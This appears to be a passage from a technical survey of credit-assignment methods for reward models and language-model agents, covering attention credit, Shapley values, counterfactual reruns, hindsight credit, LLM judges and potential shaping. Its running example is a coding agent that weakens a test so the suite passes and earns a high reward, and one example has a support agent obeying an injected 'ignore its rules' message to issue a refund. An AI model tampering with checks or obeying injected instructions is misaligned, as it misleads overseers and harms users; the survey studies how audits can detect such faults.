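Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave prefixes alone and use the attention weights from the pass over the complete text. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), gives token i the credit

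$$c_i = \alpha_i\,R(x,y), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where α_i is the weight that the last token places on token i in the final layer. The layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads, and the method averages over them. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 over the answer. The network computes these weights anyway, so the method costs almost nothing.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the total. Suppose the weakened test correctly lowered a transcript's score from 0.90 to 0.40. If 30% of the attention falls on that edit, ABC assigns it a credit of +0.12, although removing it would have raised the score by 0.50. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest attribution methods that can detect negative contributions but require more computation.

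The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards makes this worse. Subtracting 1 from every score turns the 0.40 into −0.60 and the edit's credit into −0.18, and every other token's credit becomes negative too. RED's credits would not change, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

The size of an attention weight is also a doubtful measure of influence. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the processing happens in earlier layers, so by the final layer the vector for a full stop may hold information from the entire sentence before it. In the paper's example, a film review calls some scenes disturbing to sit through but ends by praising a powerful and moving story. ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important early words.

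*Grad2Reward* (2026) also reads values from inside the network, using the gradients of a judge model, a language model that writes a verdict on an answer. The method measures how a small change in each token's vector would alter the log-probability of the verdict, then multiplies that gradient by the vector. The results can be positive or negative, but the method then applies a softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive shares summing to 1, so the final credits again lose their signs.

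### Removing steps and scoring what remains

Removing a step and scoring the transcript again is a more direct way to test whether the step affects the score. The result depends on which other steps are present. If the agent reports the same success in two steps, removing only one of them may not change the score, while removing both lowers it sharply.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, handles this by averaging. It treats the steps as players who join a group one at a time, records how much each raises the group's value on joining, and averages over every possible order. For N steps, with v(S) as the score when only the steps in the set S are present, the credit of step i is

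$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i. The credits add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set. A step that never changes the score gets zero credit, and two steps that always make the same difference get equal credit.

SCAR applies this rule to a reward model's score for a text, which Cao and colleagues divide into tokens, phrases or sentences. To calculate v(S), they keep the chosen pieces in place and replace the rest with blank spaces. In the film review, "moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2, while several words in "disturbing to sit through" get negative credit.

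The last two important steps of the coding episode show the calculation at its smallest. Steps 1 to 3 always stay in the transcript, and step 6, the summary, is left out. The recorded test output in step 5 remains exactly as it was, whether or not the edit that produced it is present. Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

| Steps in the transcript | Score |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.35 |
| 1–3 and 4 (weakens a test) | 0.40 |
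| 1–3 and 5 (reruns the tests; all pass) | 0.80 |
| 1–3, 4 and 5 | 0.85 |

With two players there are only two orders to average:

$$\phi_4 = \tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.35)+(0.85-0.80)\big] = 0.05$$

$$\phi_5 = \tfrac12\big[(0.80-0.35)+(0.85-0.40)\big] = 0.45$$

The reward model's score depends strongly on the passing tests and hardly at all on the edit that made them pass. We can't infer from this what caused the tests to pass. The third transcript in the table, where a clean test run follows an unfinished fix, could not have come from this agent on this task. Finding out what would have happened without the edit requires rerunning the environment.

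The credits match the prefix differences here because the two steps do not interact. A better reward model would give no weight to passing tests once the transcript contains the tampering. Suppose it produces the same first three scores but 0.40 for the full transcript. The prefix differences become 0.05 for step 4 and 0 for step 5, while the Shapley credits become −0.175 and 0.225, because the Shapley rule splits the lost 0.45 equally between the edit and the rerun. The negative credit correctly shows that the edit hurts the score, but the positive credit for the rerun is easy to misread. An auditor would learn more from the four scores than from either set of credits.

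Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation because they require a score for all 2^N subsets of N steps, which means 64 evaluations for 6 steps and more than 10^19 for 64 steps. SCAR needs fewer evaluations because it arranges the pieces in nested groups and computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped pieces. To credit a piece, it tries subsets within that piece's group but keeps or removes every other group as a whole. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of N, so a 64-step episode needs about 4,000 passes, each over a long transcript. The credits also depend on how the steps are grouped.

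Even with unlimited computation, text with many pieces blanked out would be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so a drop in score may reflect either the missing content or the unfamiliar gap. Cao and colleagues say that v(S) should ideally be the expected score when the agent's own policy fills in the missing pieces, and they describe blank spaces as a practical approximation. They also list as a limitation their assumption that the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. That assumption is even less safe for agent transcripts, because blanking a command leaves its output with no visible source.

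*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) addresses a similar problem for single tokens. Its method, P2T, replaces a token's vector with that of the padding token, which language models use to fill unused positions, and estimates the effect on a process reward model's score. The padding token is a real entry in the model's vocabulary rather than an artificial vector, but it can still be out of place in the middle of a sentence.

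### Learning a value for the whole episode

*SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) shows how Shapley values and prefix differences are related. If steps can be added only in the order they happened, there is only one order to average over, so each step's Shapley value equals its prefix difference. *SPRM* avoids prefix differences because small prediction errors can make a helpful step appear harmful.

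Their method learns one value for the complete episode and divides that value. The episodes are mathematics solutions with a known outcome of correct or incorrect, so the original signal comes from a verifier and not from a learned reward. The procedure has four parts:

1. A language model processes the solution and produces a vector for the question and one for each step.
2. A small recurrent network, which reads the sequence in both directions, learns to predict from these vectors whether the final answer is correct.
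3. Integrated gradients divide the prediction among the vectors, moving from all zeros to the actual values in 64 small stages.
4. A consistency check discards doubtful credits, and the signs of the rest become labels for training a process reward model.

The credits of the question and the steps add up to v(X) − v(B), where v is the network's prediction, X contains all the vectors and B is a sequence of zero vectors of the same length. The all-zero input gives a prediction close to 0.5, so a positive total means the episode looks more likely than not to be correct. The question needs its own credit because when Bao and colleagues left it out, the first step absorbed the question's effect and the labels were much worse.

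The consistency check replaces the vector of step t with zeros and measures how far the prediction falls. It then looks for interactions with up to three preceding steps. For an earlier step u, the interaction is

$$I_{t,u}=v(X)-v(X^{-t})-v(X^{-u})+v(X^{-t,-u})$$

where the superscripts show which vectors have been set to zero. The check adds half the average of the positive interactions to the direct fall in the prediction. It keeps the step's label only if this result and the integrated credit have the same sign.

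The check ignores negative interactions because they could penalise several later steps for one earlier mistake. This makes sense for mathematics, where a later step may be sound in itself, but it suits the coding example less well. For the reward model that discounts passing tests after tampering, the interaction between steps 4 and 5 is 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.80 + 0.35 = −0.45. The check would leave this value out, even though it is negative because the model correctly discounts the passing tests.

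Bao and colleagues tested the labels by training process reward models on them and measuring how well the models found the first mistake in solutions from the ProcessBench benchmark. Labels from prefix differences gave an average F1 of 35.5, and integrated credits gave 50.2. The consistency check raised this to 55.4, the same score as with a check by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding a second signal, based on how often similar steps appeared in successful solutions, raised it to 60.0.

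The method also takes much less computation than sampling. The researchers estimate that attributing a typical solution takes about 12 trillion arithmetic operations, almost all of them in the first pass through the language model. Labelling steps with 32 sampled continuations takes 393 trillion.

ProcessBench contains solutions with known first mistakes, so these results are better evidence about the steps than a rise in training reward would be. But they test how well a new model trained on the labels judges whether steps are correct, so they do not establish that the credits describe the value network accurately. The consistency check cannot establish this either, because it uses the same network. The path from zero to the real vectors also passes through inputs that correspond to no text, much like SCAR's blanks. Each step's vector comes from a language model that has processed everything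 before it, so setting the vector for step 4 to zero leaves information about step 4 in the vector for step 5.

One could apply SPRM to a learned reward by training the value network to predict the reward model's scores instead of correct answers. The credits would then describe the network's approximation of the reward model, so they could miss a fault in the reward model that the network had not learned to reproduce. Bao and colleagues tested the original method on mathematics and short programs, and left tasks without verifiable answers to future work.

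### Why better training is weak evidence

In most of their experiments, the new credits made training faster or raised the final reward. With one language model on Nectar, a dataset of ranked chat answers, RED raised the average reward from 1.46 to 3.48. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 60% of cases, up from 34%. SPRM raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test to 70.0%, compared with 65.2% when training used only the correctness of the final answer.

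Chan et al. and Cao et al. also included a baseline that spreads the score evenly over all tokens, so it carries no information about which tokens mattered. The table gives the average reward in each experiment, and figures are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Score at the end only | Spread evenly | Proposed credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| ABC, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
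| ABC, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR, instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In ABC's dialogue experiment, spreading the reward evenly achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 gain, so most of the benefit came from having rewards throughout the answer, and little from where ABC placed them. SCAR's summarisation results show the opposite pattern. Spreading the reward evenly also hurt results on film reviews in one paper and helped in the other, although both used GPT-2 and the same collection of reviews. On Nectar, Li and colleagues found that ABC did worse than leaving the score at the end (−0.43 against 1.46). They suggest that attention weights fail to capture the reward model's true credits, but a training result alone cannot confirm that explanation.

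Li and colleagues also added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last one to preserve the total. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among rewards within an answer, training on the noisy rewards worked better than training on a single final reward. They present this as a strength, and it is one for training, but it also means that credits can be badly wrong about individual tokens and still produce a better agent. In theory, dividing the reward in these ways doesn't change the best policy, only how easily training reaches it. Chan and colleagues found that ABC made returns easier to predict during training, which helps the learning algorithm whether or not the credits are faithful.

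A higher score can also mean that the agent has become better at exploiting a faulty reward. Chan and colleagues warn that making a reward easier to optimise could worsen this problem, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments. For example, in one run with separate models scoring helpfulness and harm, RED raised average helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27, while the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%.

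*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which studies agents that act over many turns, includes a better control. It randomly shuffles the credits among the actions in an episode, changing their placement but not their values. If training suffers, the placement must have mattered. But the original placement may help because it picks out good actions, even if it misrepresents what the reward model responded to. For example, an attribution that gave the weakened test a large negative credit would probably train a more honest coding agent, but it would misdescribe a reward model that raised its score by 0.05 at that step.

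## How can one find which step caused the final score?

When the Shapley calculation removed the coding agent's edit to the test file, the clean test output that followed it stayed in place. To find out what the edit caused, someone has to restore the agent and its files to their state just before it, change what the agent does there, let the episode continue and score the new ending. This is a counterfactual rerun. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), writes the effect of an event e_i in episode τ as

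$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing])$$

where U is the final score and the second term is the score after deleting or replacing the event and running the rest again. In most of the work on reruns, U comes from a verifier or a rule for bad outcomes. To study a learned reward, U must be that model's score for each finished rerun. These transcripts are complete and real, so the reward model doesn't have to score text with holes in it.

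### The coding example with the tests rerun

As before, every transcript includes steps 1 to 3 and omits the closing summary, and the same reward model scores them all. Now the test output at step 5 comes from actually running the tests.

| Steps taken | Score with the recorded output | Score with the tests rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1–3 and 4 (weakens a test) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1–3 and 5 (reruns the tests) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
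| 1–3, 4 and 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Only one number changes. Without the edit, the rerun shows a failure and the score is 0.30 instead of 0.80. The Shapley credits become

$$\phi_4 = \tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.35)+(0.85-0.30)\big] = 0.30$$

$$\phi_5 = \tfrac12\big[(0.30-0.35)+(0.85-0.40)\big] = 0.20$$

The credits still add up to 0.50, but the edit now has the larger share. With the output held fixed, the edit's credit was 0.05 and the rerun's was 0.45. Both calculations are correct. Holding the output fixed shows which text the reward model responds to, mainly the passing tests, while regenerating the output shows what caused that text, mainly the edit.

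The measured effect of a step also depends on what the agent does after the step is changed. Suppose the episode no longer stops at step 5, so that an agent that leaves the test alone sees the failure and carries on. If it gives up half the time, scoring 0.30, and repairs the bug the other half, scoring 0.92, its average score is 0.61. The edit then raised the score by 0.29, to the recorded 0.90. If the agent always repairs the bug, its average is 0.92, and the edit lowered the score by 0.02. The edit and the reward model are the same in both cases. A small causal effect therefore doesn't show that the reward model is sound, since it still gave the tampered episode 0.90.

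### Causal Agent Replay

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the step that most determined the outcome. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but it only carries out the decision the agent made in the step before.

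Shah's open-source tool can change an episode in five ways:

- draw the action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace the observation that came back
- edit the history the agent sees
- switch to a different model from that step on.

Other methods use only one of these changes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, changes an observation by deleting one of the ten documents a search returned. It then replays the search agent from that step, and repeats the process for every document in every search.

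Shah's attribution tool keeps all actions before step k as recorded, resamples the action at step k, and lets the agent run to the end K times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run and reports a confidence interval. The replacement action is whatever the agent would normally do in that situation, so nobody has to invent a better one.

Redrawing step 10 also redraws every step after it. If the decision that causes the failure comes at step 50, redrawing from step 10 gives the agent a second chance at step 50, so an irrelevant early step appears to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose interval still excludes zero, called the point of commitment. Redrawing a later step no longer prevents the failure. In the coding episode, the point of commitment would probably be step 4, because rerunning the tests differently cannot help once the agent has weakened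 one.

The rule is less reliable in long episodes. If the scores are noisy, around 15 of 300 steps could have 95% intervals that exclude zero by chance, and because the rule favours the latest of these, it may pick a step that is too late. With too few reruns, the interval at the true step may be too wide to exclude zero, and the rule then picks an earlier step.

Testing one step at a time also fails when two steps cause a bad outcome only together, so Shah estimates Shapley values for these cases. For a set S of steps held at their recorded actions, v(S) is the chance of a bad outcome when the agent redraws all the other steps. This is close to what Cao and colleagues called the ideal for SCAR, where the agent's own policy fills in the missing pieces. Shah's tool averages each step's effect on v(S) over randomly sampled orders of the steps, and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce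 noise.

Shah tested both estimators on artificial episodes with a known cause. In a three-step episode with one decisive step in the middle, the single-step method found that step. In another episode, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley credits were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. That total is 1 − q², which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3. Redrawing the first of the two steps also redraws the second and prevents 91% of failures, while redrawing only the second prevents 70%. The single-step effects would therefore add up to 1.61, well over the true total.

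These tests show that the arithmetic works for three steps and a simple rule. In real episodes, hosted language models can give different outputs for the same input even at their most deterministic setting, so the tool reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. Shah also uses mocked tools in place of real ones with side effects, such as one that sends email. In long episodes, the Shapley version can force a recorded action into a situation where it makes no sense, such as editing a file that the agent never created in the replay.

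*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests a step by replacing its action with a different one. A language model is given the failed step and feedback on the failure, then writes three small corrections. The step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. By this test, the corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed episodes (42.7%) across mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. Only the programming tasks had an environment in which episodes could be rerun. For the other three, a model predicted whether the corrected episode would have succeeded.

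The two methods also measure different things. CausalFlow can mark a step as responsible because an unusually good correction would have made the episode succeed, even if the agent would never have thought of that correction. A correction written with knowledge of the failure may also do work that belonged to later steps.

### Resets in language-model reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to rerun than a software task because the state is just the text so far. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use this during training in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. They return to an earlier point in a failed solution, sample four new endings and score them with a verifier. Each ending's credit is its reward minus the average of the four rewards, divided by their standard deviation. The shared opening gets no credit or blame from the comparison.

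One way to choose where to restart is to pick a reasoning step at random. Another is to have the model read its own failed solution, name the first wrong step and restart just before it. Theoretical analysis predicts that the second method will work better when few states offer a clearly better action. If one state in ten offers such an action, an oracle that could identify those states would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 100.

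Random resets did about as well as GRPO, the training method that spreads one score over the whole attempt. Training did better with resets at the step the model named, which gave the best result on 7 of 10 reasoning tests for one model and 6 of 10 for another. These resets also reached the same pass rate on programming problems two to three times faster. Every method used 8 attempts per problem, so the gain did not come from extra sampling.

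But the model often named the wrong step. On programming problems with about 17 reasoning steps, only around half the resets came at or before the point where Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, placed the first error. At least one of the four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time after these resets, compared with 16.3% after resets that came later. *InT* gives the model a reference solution to compare with its own. The model finds its first error and writes a one-step correction, and the researchers train it on the steps before the error plus that correction. This training, followed by reinforcement learning, raised a small model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics by nearly 14%.

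Comparing endings after a reset shows only that something after the reset made the difference, because all the tokens of a new ending receive the same credit. Samanta and colleagues also rely on verifiable rewards and leave long agent tasks to future work.

### Credit from hindsight

Sometimes nobody can restore the environment, and only the records remain. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, estimate an action's effect from recorded episodes by comparing two probabilities. One is π(a|s), the chance that the agent takes action a in state s. The other is h(a|s, z), the chance that it took that action given that the episode went on to return z. By Bayes' rule,

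$$\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)}$$

so the ratio shows how many times more likely the action made that return. A ratio of 1 means that the action was irrelevant to it.

Suppose the coding agent weakens a test in 20% of its episodes from a given state, and half of all successful episodes from that state contain the edit. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 30% of all episodes succeed, then 75% of those with the edit do. The advantage follows from

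$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\right)Z \;\middle|\; s,a\right]$$

where Z is the return. With 1 for success and 0 for failure, this gives 0.75 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.45, the same as 75% minus 30%. The ratio can stand in for a rerun because the state contains everything that influenced the agent's choice, and the rest was chance. If the record leaves out part of what the agent saw, this argument fails.

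Learning h is difficult. States rarely repeat exactly, so Harutyunyan and colleagues train a network to predict the action from the state and what followed. They tested this on small tasks built to expose particular problems. In one, the first choice decides the last reward, and random rewards arrive in between. The version that used the total return did no better than ordinary training on this task because it had to model the random rewards. A version that used the later state reached was the most robust. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also discusses practical problems in estimating the ratio.

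*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, which assigns credit without training a second network. HCAPO adds the successful final state to the language model's prompt and measures the probability the model now gives to each action it took. An action's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, adjusted by a temperature setting. HCAPO divides this score by the average for all actions in the episode, limits the result to a fixed range and multiplies it by the discounted return.

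That average is a poor substitute for π(a|s). Tan and colleagues justify it by noting that an action's ordinary probability is its hindsight probability averaged over possible outcomes, but they average over different actions in one episode, which gives a different quantity. Suppose the episode's average is 0.6. A routine action with probability 0.95 both before and after the model is given the outcome has a true ratio of 1, but HCAPO gives it about 1.6. A surprising but decisive action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 has a true ratio of 3, but HCAPO gives it 0.5. The method may therefore reward predictable actions more than influential ones.

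HCAPO still trains better agents than GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO, which also assigns credit to steps, reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so most of the gain may not depend on hindsight. HCAPO also has a problem for audits, because it sets negative hindsight signals to zero in successful episodes and so could not mark down the edit to the test file in an episode that passed.

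### Why one outcome is a noisy measure

GiGPO finds situations that occur in several attempts at the same task and compares the returns that followed, so the credit it gives an action includes noise from later actions. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two WebShop episodes in which the agent correctly clicked the same flavour option on the same page. The agent completed the purchase in 8 steps in one episode, but in the other it went back to the search results and took 23, which lowered its discounted return. GiGPO gave the click +3.33 in the short episode and −1.51 in the long one.

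AdaStep multiplies the step-level credit by a weight before adding it to the credit for the whole episode:

$$w(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}$$

The numerator is the variance in expected return across the actions the agent might take in state s. The denominator is the total variance in returns from that state. Suppose the agent chooses evenly between two actions that succeed 60% and 40% of the time. The variance between actions is 0.01 and the total is 0.25, so the weight is 0.04, meaning the choice explains 4% of the variance. With success rates of 90% and 10%, the weight is 0.64. In the shopping example, the two credits became 1.07 and 0.35.

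Wang and colleagues also checked how accurate the credits were, which few training papers do. On 3,666 groups of repeated WebShop states, AdaStep's credits had the lowest squared error against advantages estimated from separate episodes. Success on WebShop rose from 77.6% with GiGPO to 82.4% with AdaStep. But estimating the weight requires at least two different actions in the same state, with at least two returns for each. Without that data, AdaStep generally leaves the noisy credit at full strength, because that trained the best agents. Long coding episodes may rarely reach identical states, so AdaStep could seldom estimate the weight there.

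Shrinking limits the damage from a noisy estimate, but learning more about the step takes more reruns. For a pass-or-fail outcome with a chance of passing near 50%, the 95% interval for the estimated pass rate is about ±22 percentage points with 20 reruns, ±10 with 100 and ±5 with 400.

### Asking a language model which steps mattered

Asking a language model to judge the recorded steps takes much less computation. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a model receives the task, the numbered steps and the final score, and labels every step GOOD (+1) or BAD (−1) in a single reading. If the score is positive, a step is GOOD when it contributed to the solution and BAD when it was irrelevant or harmful. If the score is zero or negative, only a step that corrected or reduced an error is GOOD.

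The judge is given the score before it explains it, and its instructions don't separate whether a step contributed to the score from whether the step was good. In the coding episode, which scored 0.90, one judge could label the edit GOOD because it helped produce the score, while another could label it BAD because it fixed nothing. Neither label would show how the edit affected the reward model's score, because the judge only gives an opinion about the record and never examines the reward model.

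*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ties the judge more closely to the reward. The judge writes criteria for each task, decides whether each finished episode passes or fails each one, and cites the steps behind each verdict. The reward is the number of passes minus failures, divided by the number of criteria that applied. A step's quality is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. If an episode's reward is above average, its steps get credit in proportion to their quality. If the reward is below average, they get blame in proportion to one minus their quality. For example, a step cited by three passed criteria and one failed criterion has a weight of 0.75 in an above-average episode and 0.25 in a below-average one.

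Here the judge's verdicts are the reward, so its citations are at least the stated reasons for the score. They may not be what determined the verdicts, which one could check by removing a cited step and judging again. Credit also cannot change sign within an episode, so a harmful step in an above-average episode cannot get less than zero credit.

Step credit raised success on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, from 82.1% to 85.3% when the judge wrote criteria for each task. With one fixed set of criteria it added only 0.8 points, and on a harder set of tasks it lowered success from 60.5% to 59.4%. Gandhi and colleagues warn that better task performance does not establish that credit goes to the right steps. More direct evidence comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent episodes. Bonagiri and colleagues report that the best models available at the time identified the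 decisive step from the record alone in only 14.2% of cases. Newer models may well do better.

### The cost for a long episode

For an episode of 300 steps, a rerun from a randomly chosen step takes about 150 new steps on average. The table uses this average to estimate the extra work for each method. The sample sizes for Causal Agent Replay are assumed.

| Method | Extra work for one 300-step episode |
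|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay, 20 reruns of every step | About 3,000 full episodes |
| Causal Agent Replay, Shapley values from 50 orders with 5 reruns per set | About 75,000 reruns, most of them nearly full length |
| CausalFlow, 3 corrections of every step | About 450 full episodes |
| One reset at the middle with 4 new endings | About 2 full episodes, plus a reading to choose the step |
| HCAPO | Scoring the existing actions again, with no new steps |
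| AdaStep | Simple arithmetic, if other episodes reach the same states |
| Language-model judge | One or a few readings of the transcript |

At 2,000 tokens a step, roughly the rate in the software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, 20 reruns of every step would take about 1.8 billion tokens. Scoring with HCAPO took 8.3% of total training time in experiments by Tan and colleagues, and AdaStep added about 1% to the time GiGPO spends calculating credit. DRACO's judge cost $1,607 per 100 rounds of training, or about 17 cents an episode, for episodes that usually ran to fewer than 20 steps. Using the agent's own model as the judge cut this to $316, even though it scored each episode three times and passed a criterion only if all three scorings agreed. That rule guards against leniency. In a separate check where the agent's model scored only once, without reasoning first, it passed 30.4% of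 the criteria that the stronger judge had failed.

Rerunning only a few suspicious steps makes the compute-heavy methods practical. Twenty reruns at each of five steps take about as much compute as 50 full episodes. The result then depends on which steps are shortlisted, and a low-compute judge may leave out the step that mattered, much as the models in the reset experiments restarted too late about half the time.

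## When is the division among steps unique?

With one reward model, the coding agent's edit to a test file got a credit of 0.05 when the calculation kept the original test output and 0.30 when it reran the tests. Before treating a step's credit as evidence about a reward, an auditor needs to know whether an equally valid calculation would have given a different credit.

The division among steps can fail to be unique for two reasons. If a learned reward outputs a number for every step, many other sets of step rewards may fit the whole-episode judgements it was trained on equally well. A learned reward that outputs only a total contains no step rewards to discover, so each attribution method creates its own.

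### Potential shaping

Let Φ be a function that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. Potential shaping replaces each step's reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the state after the step. For example, Φ could measure how close a robot is to its goal, so that it gains reward for approaching and loses reward for retreating. Here is a four-step episode without discounting (γ = 1), where the potential is 0 once the episode has ended.

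| Step | Original reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | | | 1 |

The original rewards give step 4 all the credit. The shaped rewards make step 3 look decisive and step 2 look like a mistake. The totals agree because the intermediate potentials cancel, just as intermediate scores do in prefix differences. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. Over T steps, shaping changes the return by γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first state, the last state and the length.

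If every episode starts at the same potential and ends at zero, shaping changes all returns by the same amount. Jenner and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with proving that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, however the environment responds to actions. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that the potential must end at zero in finite episodes. If a time limit stopped the example after step 3, the original total would be 0 and the shaped total 0.9.

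How much shaping can change the division among steps depends on how often states recur. A robot in a small maze can return to a square, and the square must have the same potential on each visit. Without discounting, shaping therefore can't change the total reward around a loop. But if the state is the whole transcript, as it effectively is for a language-model agent, no state ever recurs within an episode. Shaping can then turn any division of the episode's score into any other with the same total. The potential needed after each step is the running total of the shaped rewards minus that of the original rewards. In the example, the running totals are 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 for the shaped rewards and 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the original rewards, which gives the potentials in the table: 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0. The only remaining constraint is that episodes that begin with the same steps must have the same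 rewards for those steps.

### What comparisons can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. They assume unlimited data, finitely many states and actions, a fully observed state, and a reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Episodes are infinite, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so a task that ends is treated as staying in a final state with zero reward. They assume people's noisy choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to discounted returns with a fixed level of noise.

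| What people compare | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Complete episodes, with noisy choices | Potential shaping with one shared potential for all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments of any length, with noisy choices | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Complete episodes, with error-free choices | At least the same as for noisy choices, plus multiplication of all rewards by a positive number |
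| Fragments, with error-free choices | Rewards of impossible transitions and multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero |

The third row is only a lower bound, and the researchers note that in some environments the data leave more of the division undetermined. The condition on starting states matters because shaping lowers each return by the potential of its first state. If two starting states had different potentials, comparing episodes that begin in one with episodes that begin in the other would reveal the difference. Developers of coding agents often compare attempts at the same task, and those comparisons would allow each task to have a different starting potential.

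Fragments settle the question because potentials no longer cancel in the same way. In the four-step example, step 4 beats step 3 by 1 to 0 under the original rewards, but step 3 beats step 4 by 0.7 to 0.1 under the shaped ones. The proof for noisy choices compares a single step with an empty fragment in which nothing happens. If P is the probability that people prefer the step, then

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

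where β sets how consistently people choose. With β = 1, a step that people prefer to nothing 73% of the time has a reward of 1.

No labeller compares a step with nothing, though, and Skalse and colleagues leave limits on fragment length to future work. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward, since both sums rise by the same amount. This constant can change how an agent behaves. An agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there, but if 2 is added to each step, it gains 1 per step for staying away. Because the constant is unknown, a negative value in a reward model trained on such comparisons doesn't necessarily mark a bad step.

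Noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. Someone who never makes mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their rankings can't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is only if the prize is 11. The extra information from noise depends on assuming a formula for the mistakes, which real people are unlikely to follow exactly.

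Similar work covers rewards inferred from demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses what happens when the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results to finite episodes with possibly infinite sets of states and actions. Neither result would identify the step rewards in a model trained on comparisons of whole transcripts.

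This uncertainty is tolerable in training because all the shaped versions have the same best policies. Auditing where the reward went requires a quantity that shaping does not change, such as the advantage, which is the action-value Q^π(s, a) minus the state value V^π(s). Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers both values by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. Two analysts with differently shaped versions of a reward would therefore calculate the same advantages, provided that they agree on the policy and can estimate its future returns.

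### Preferences about rewards or about mistakes

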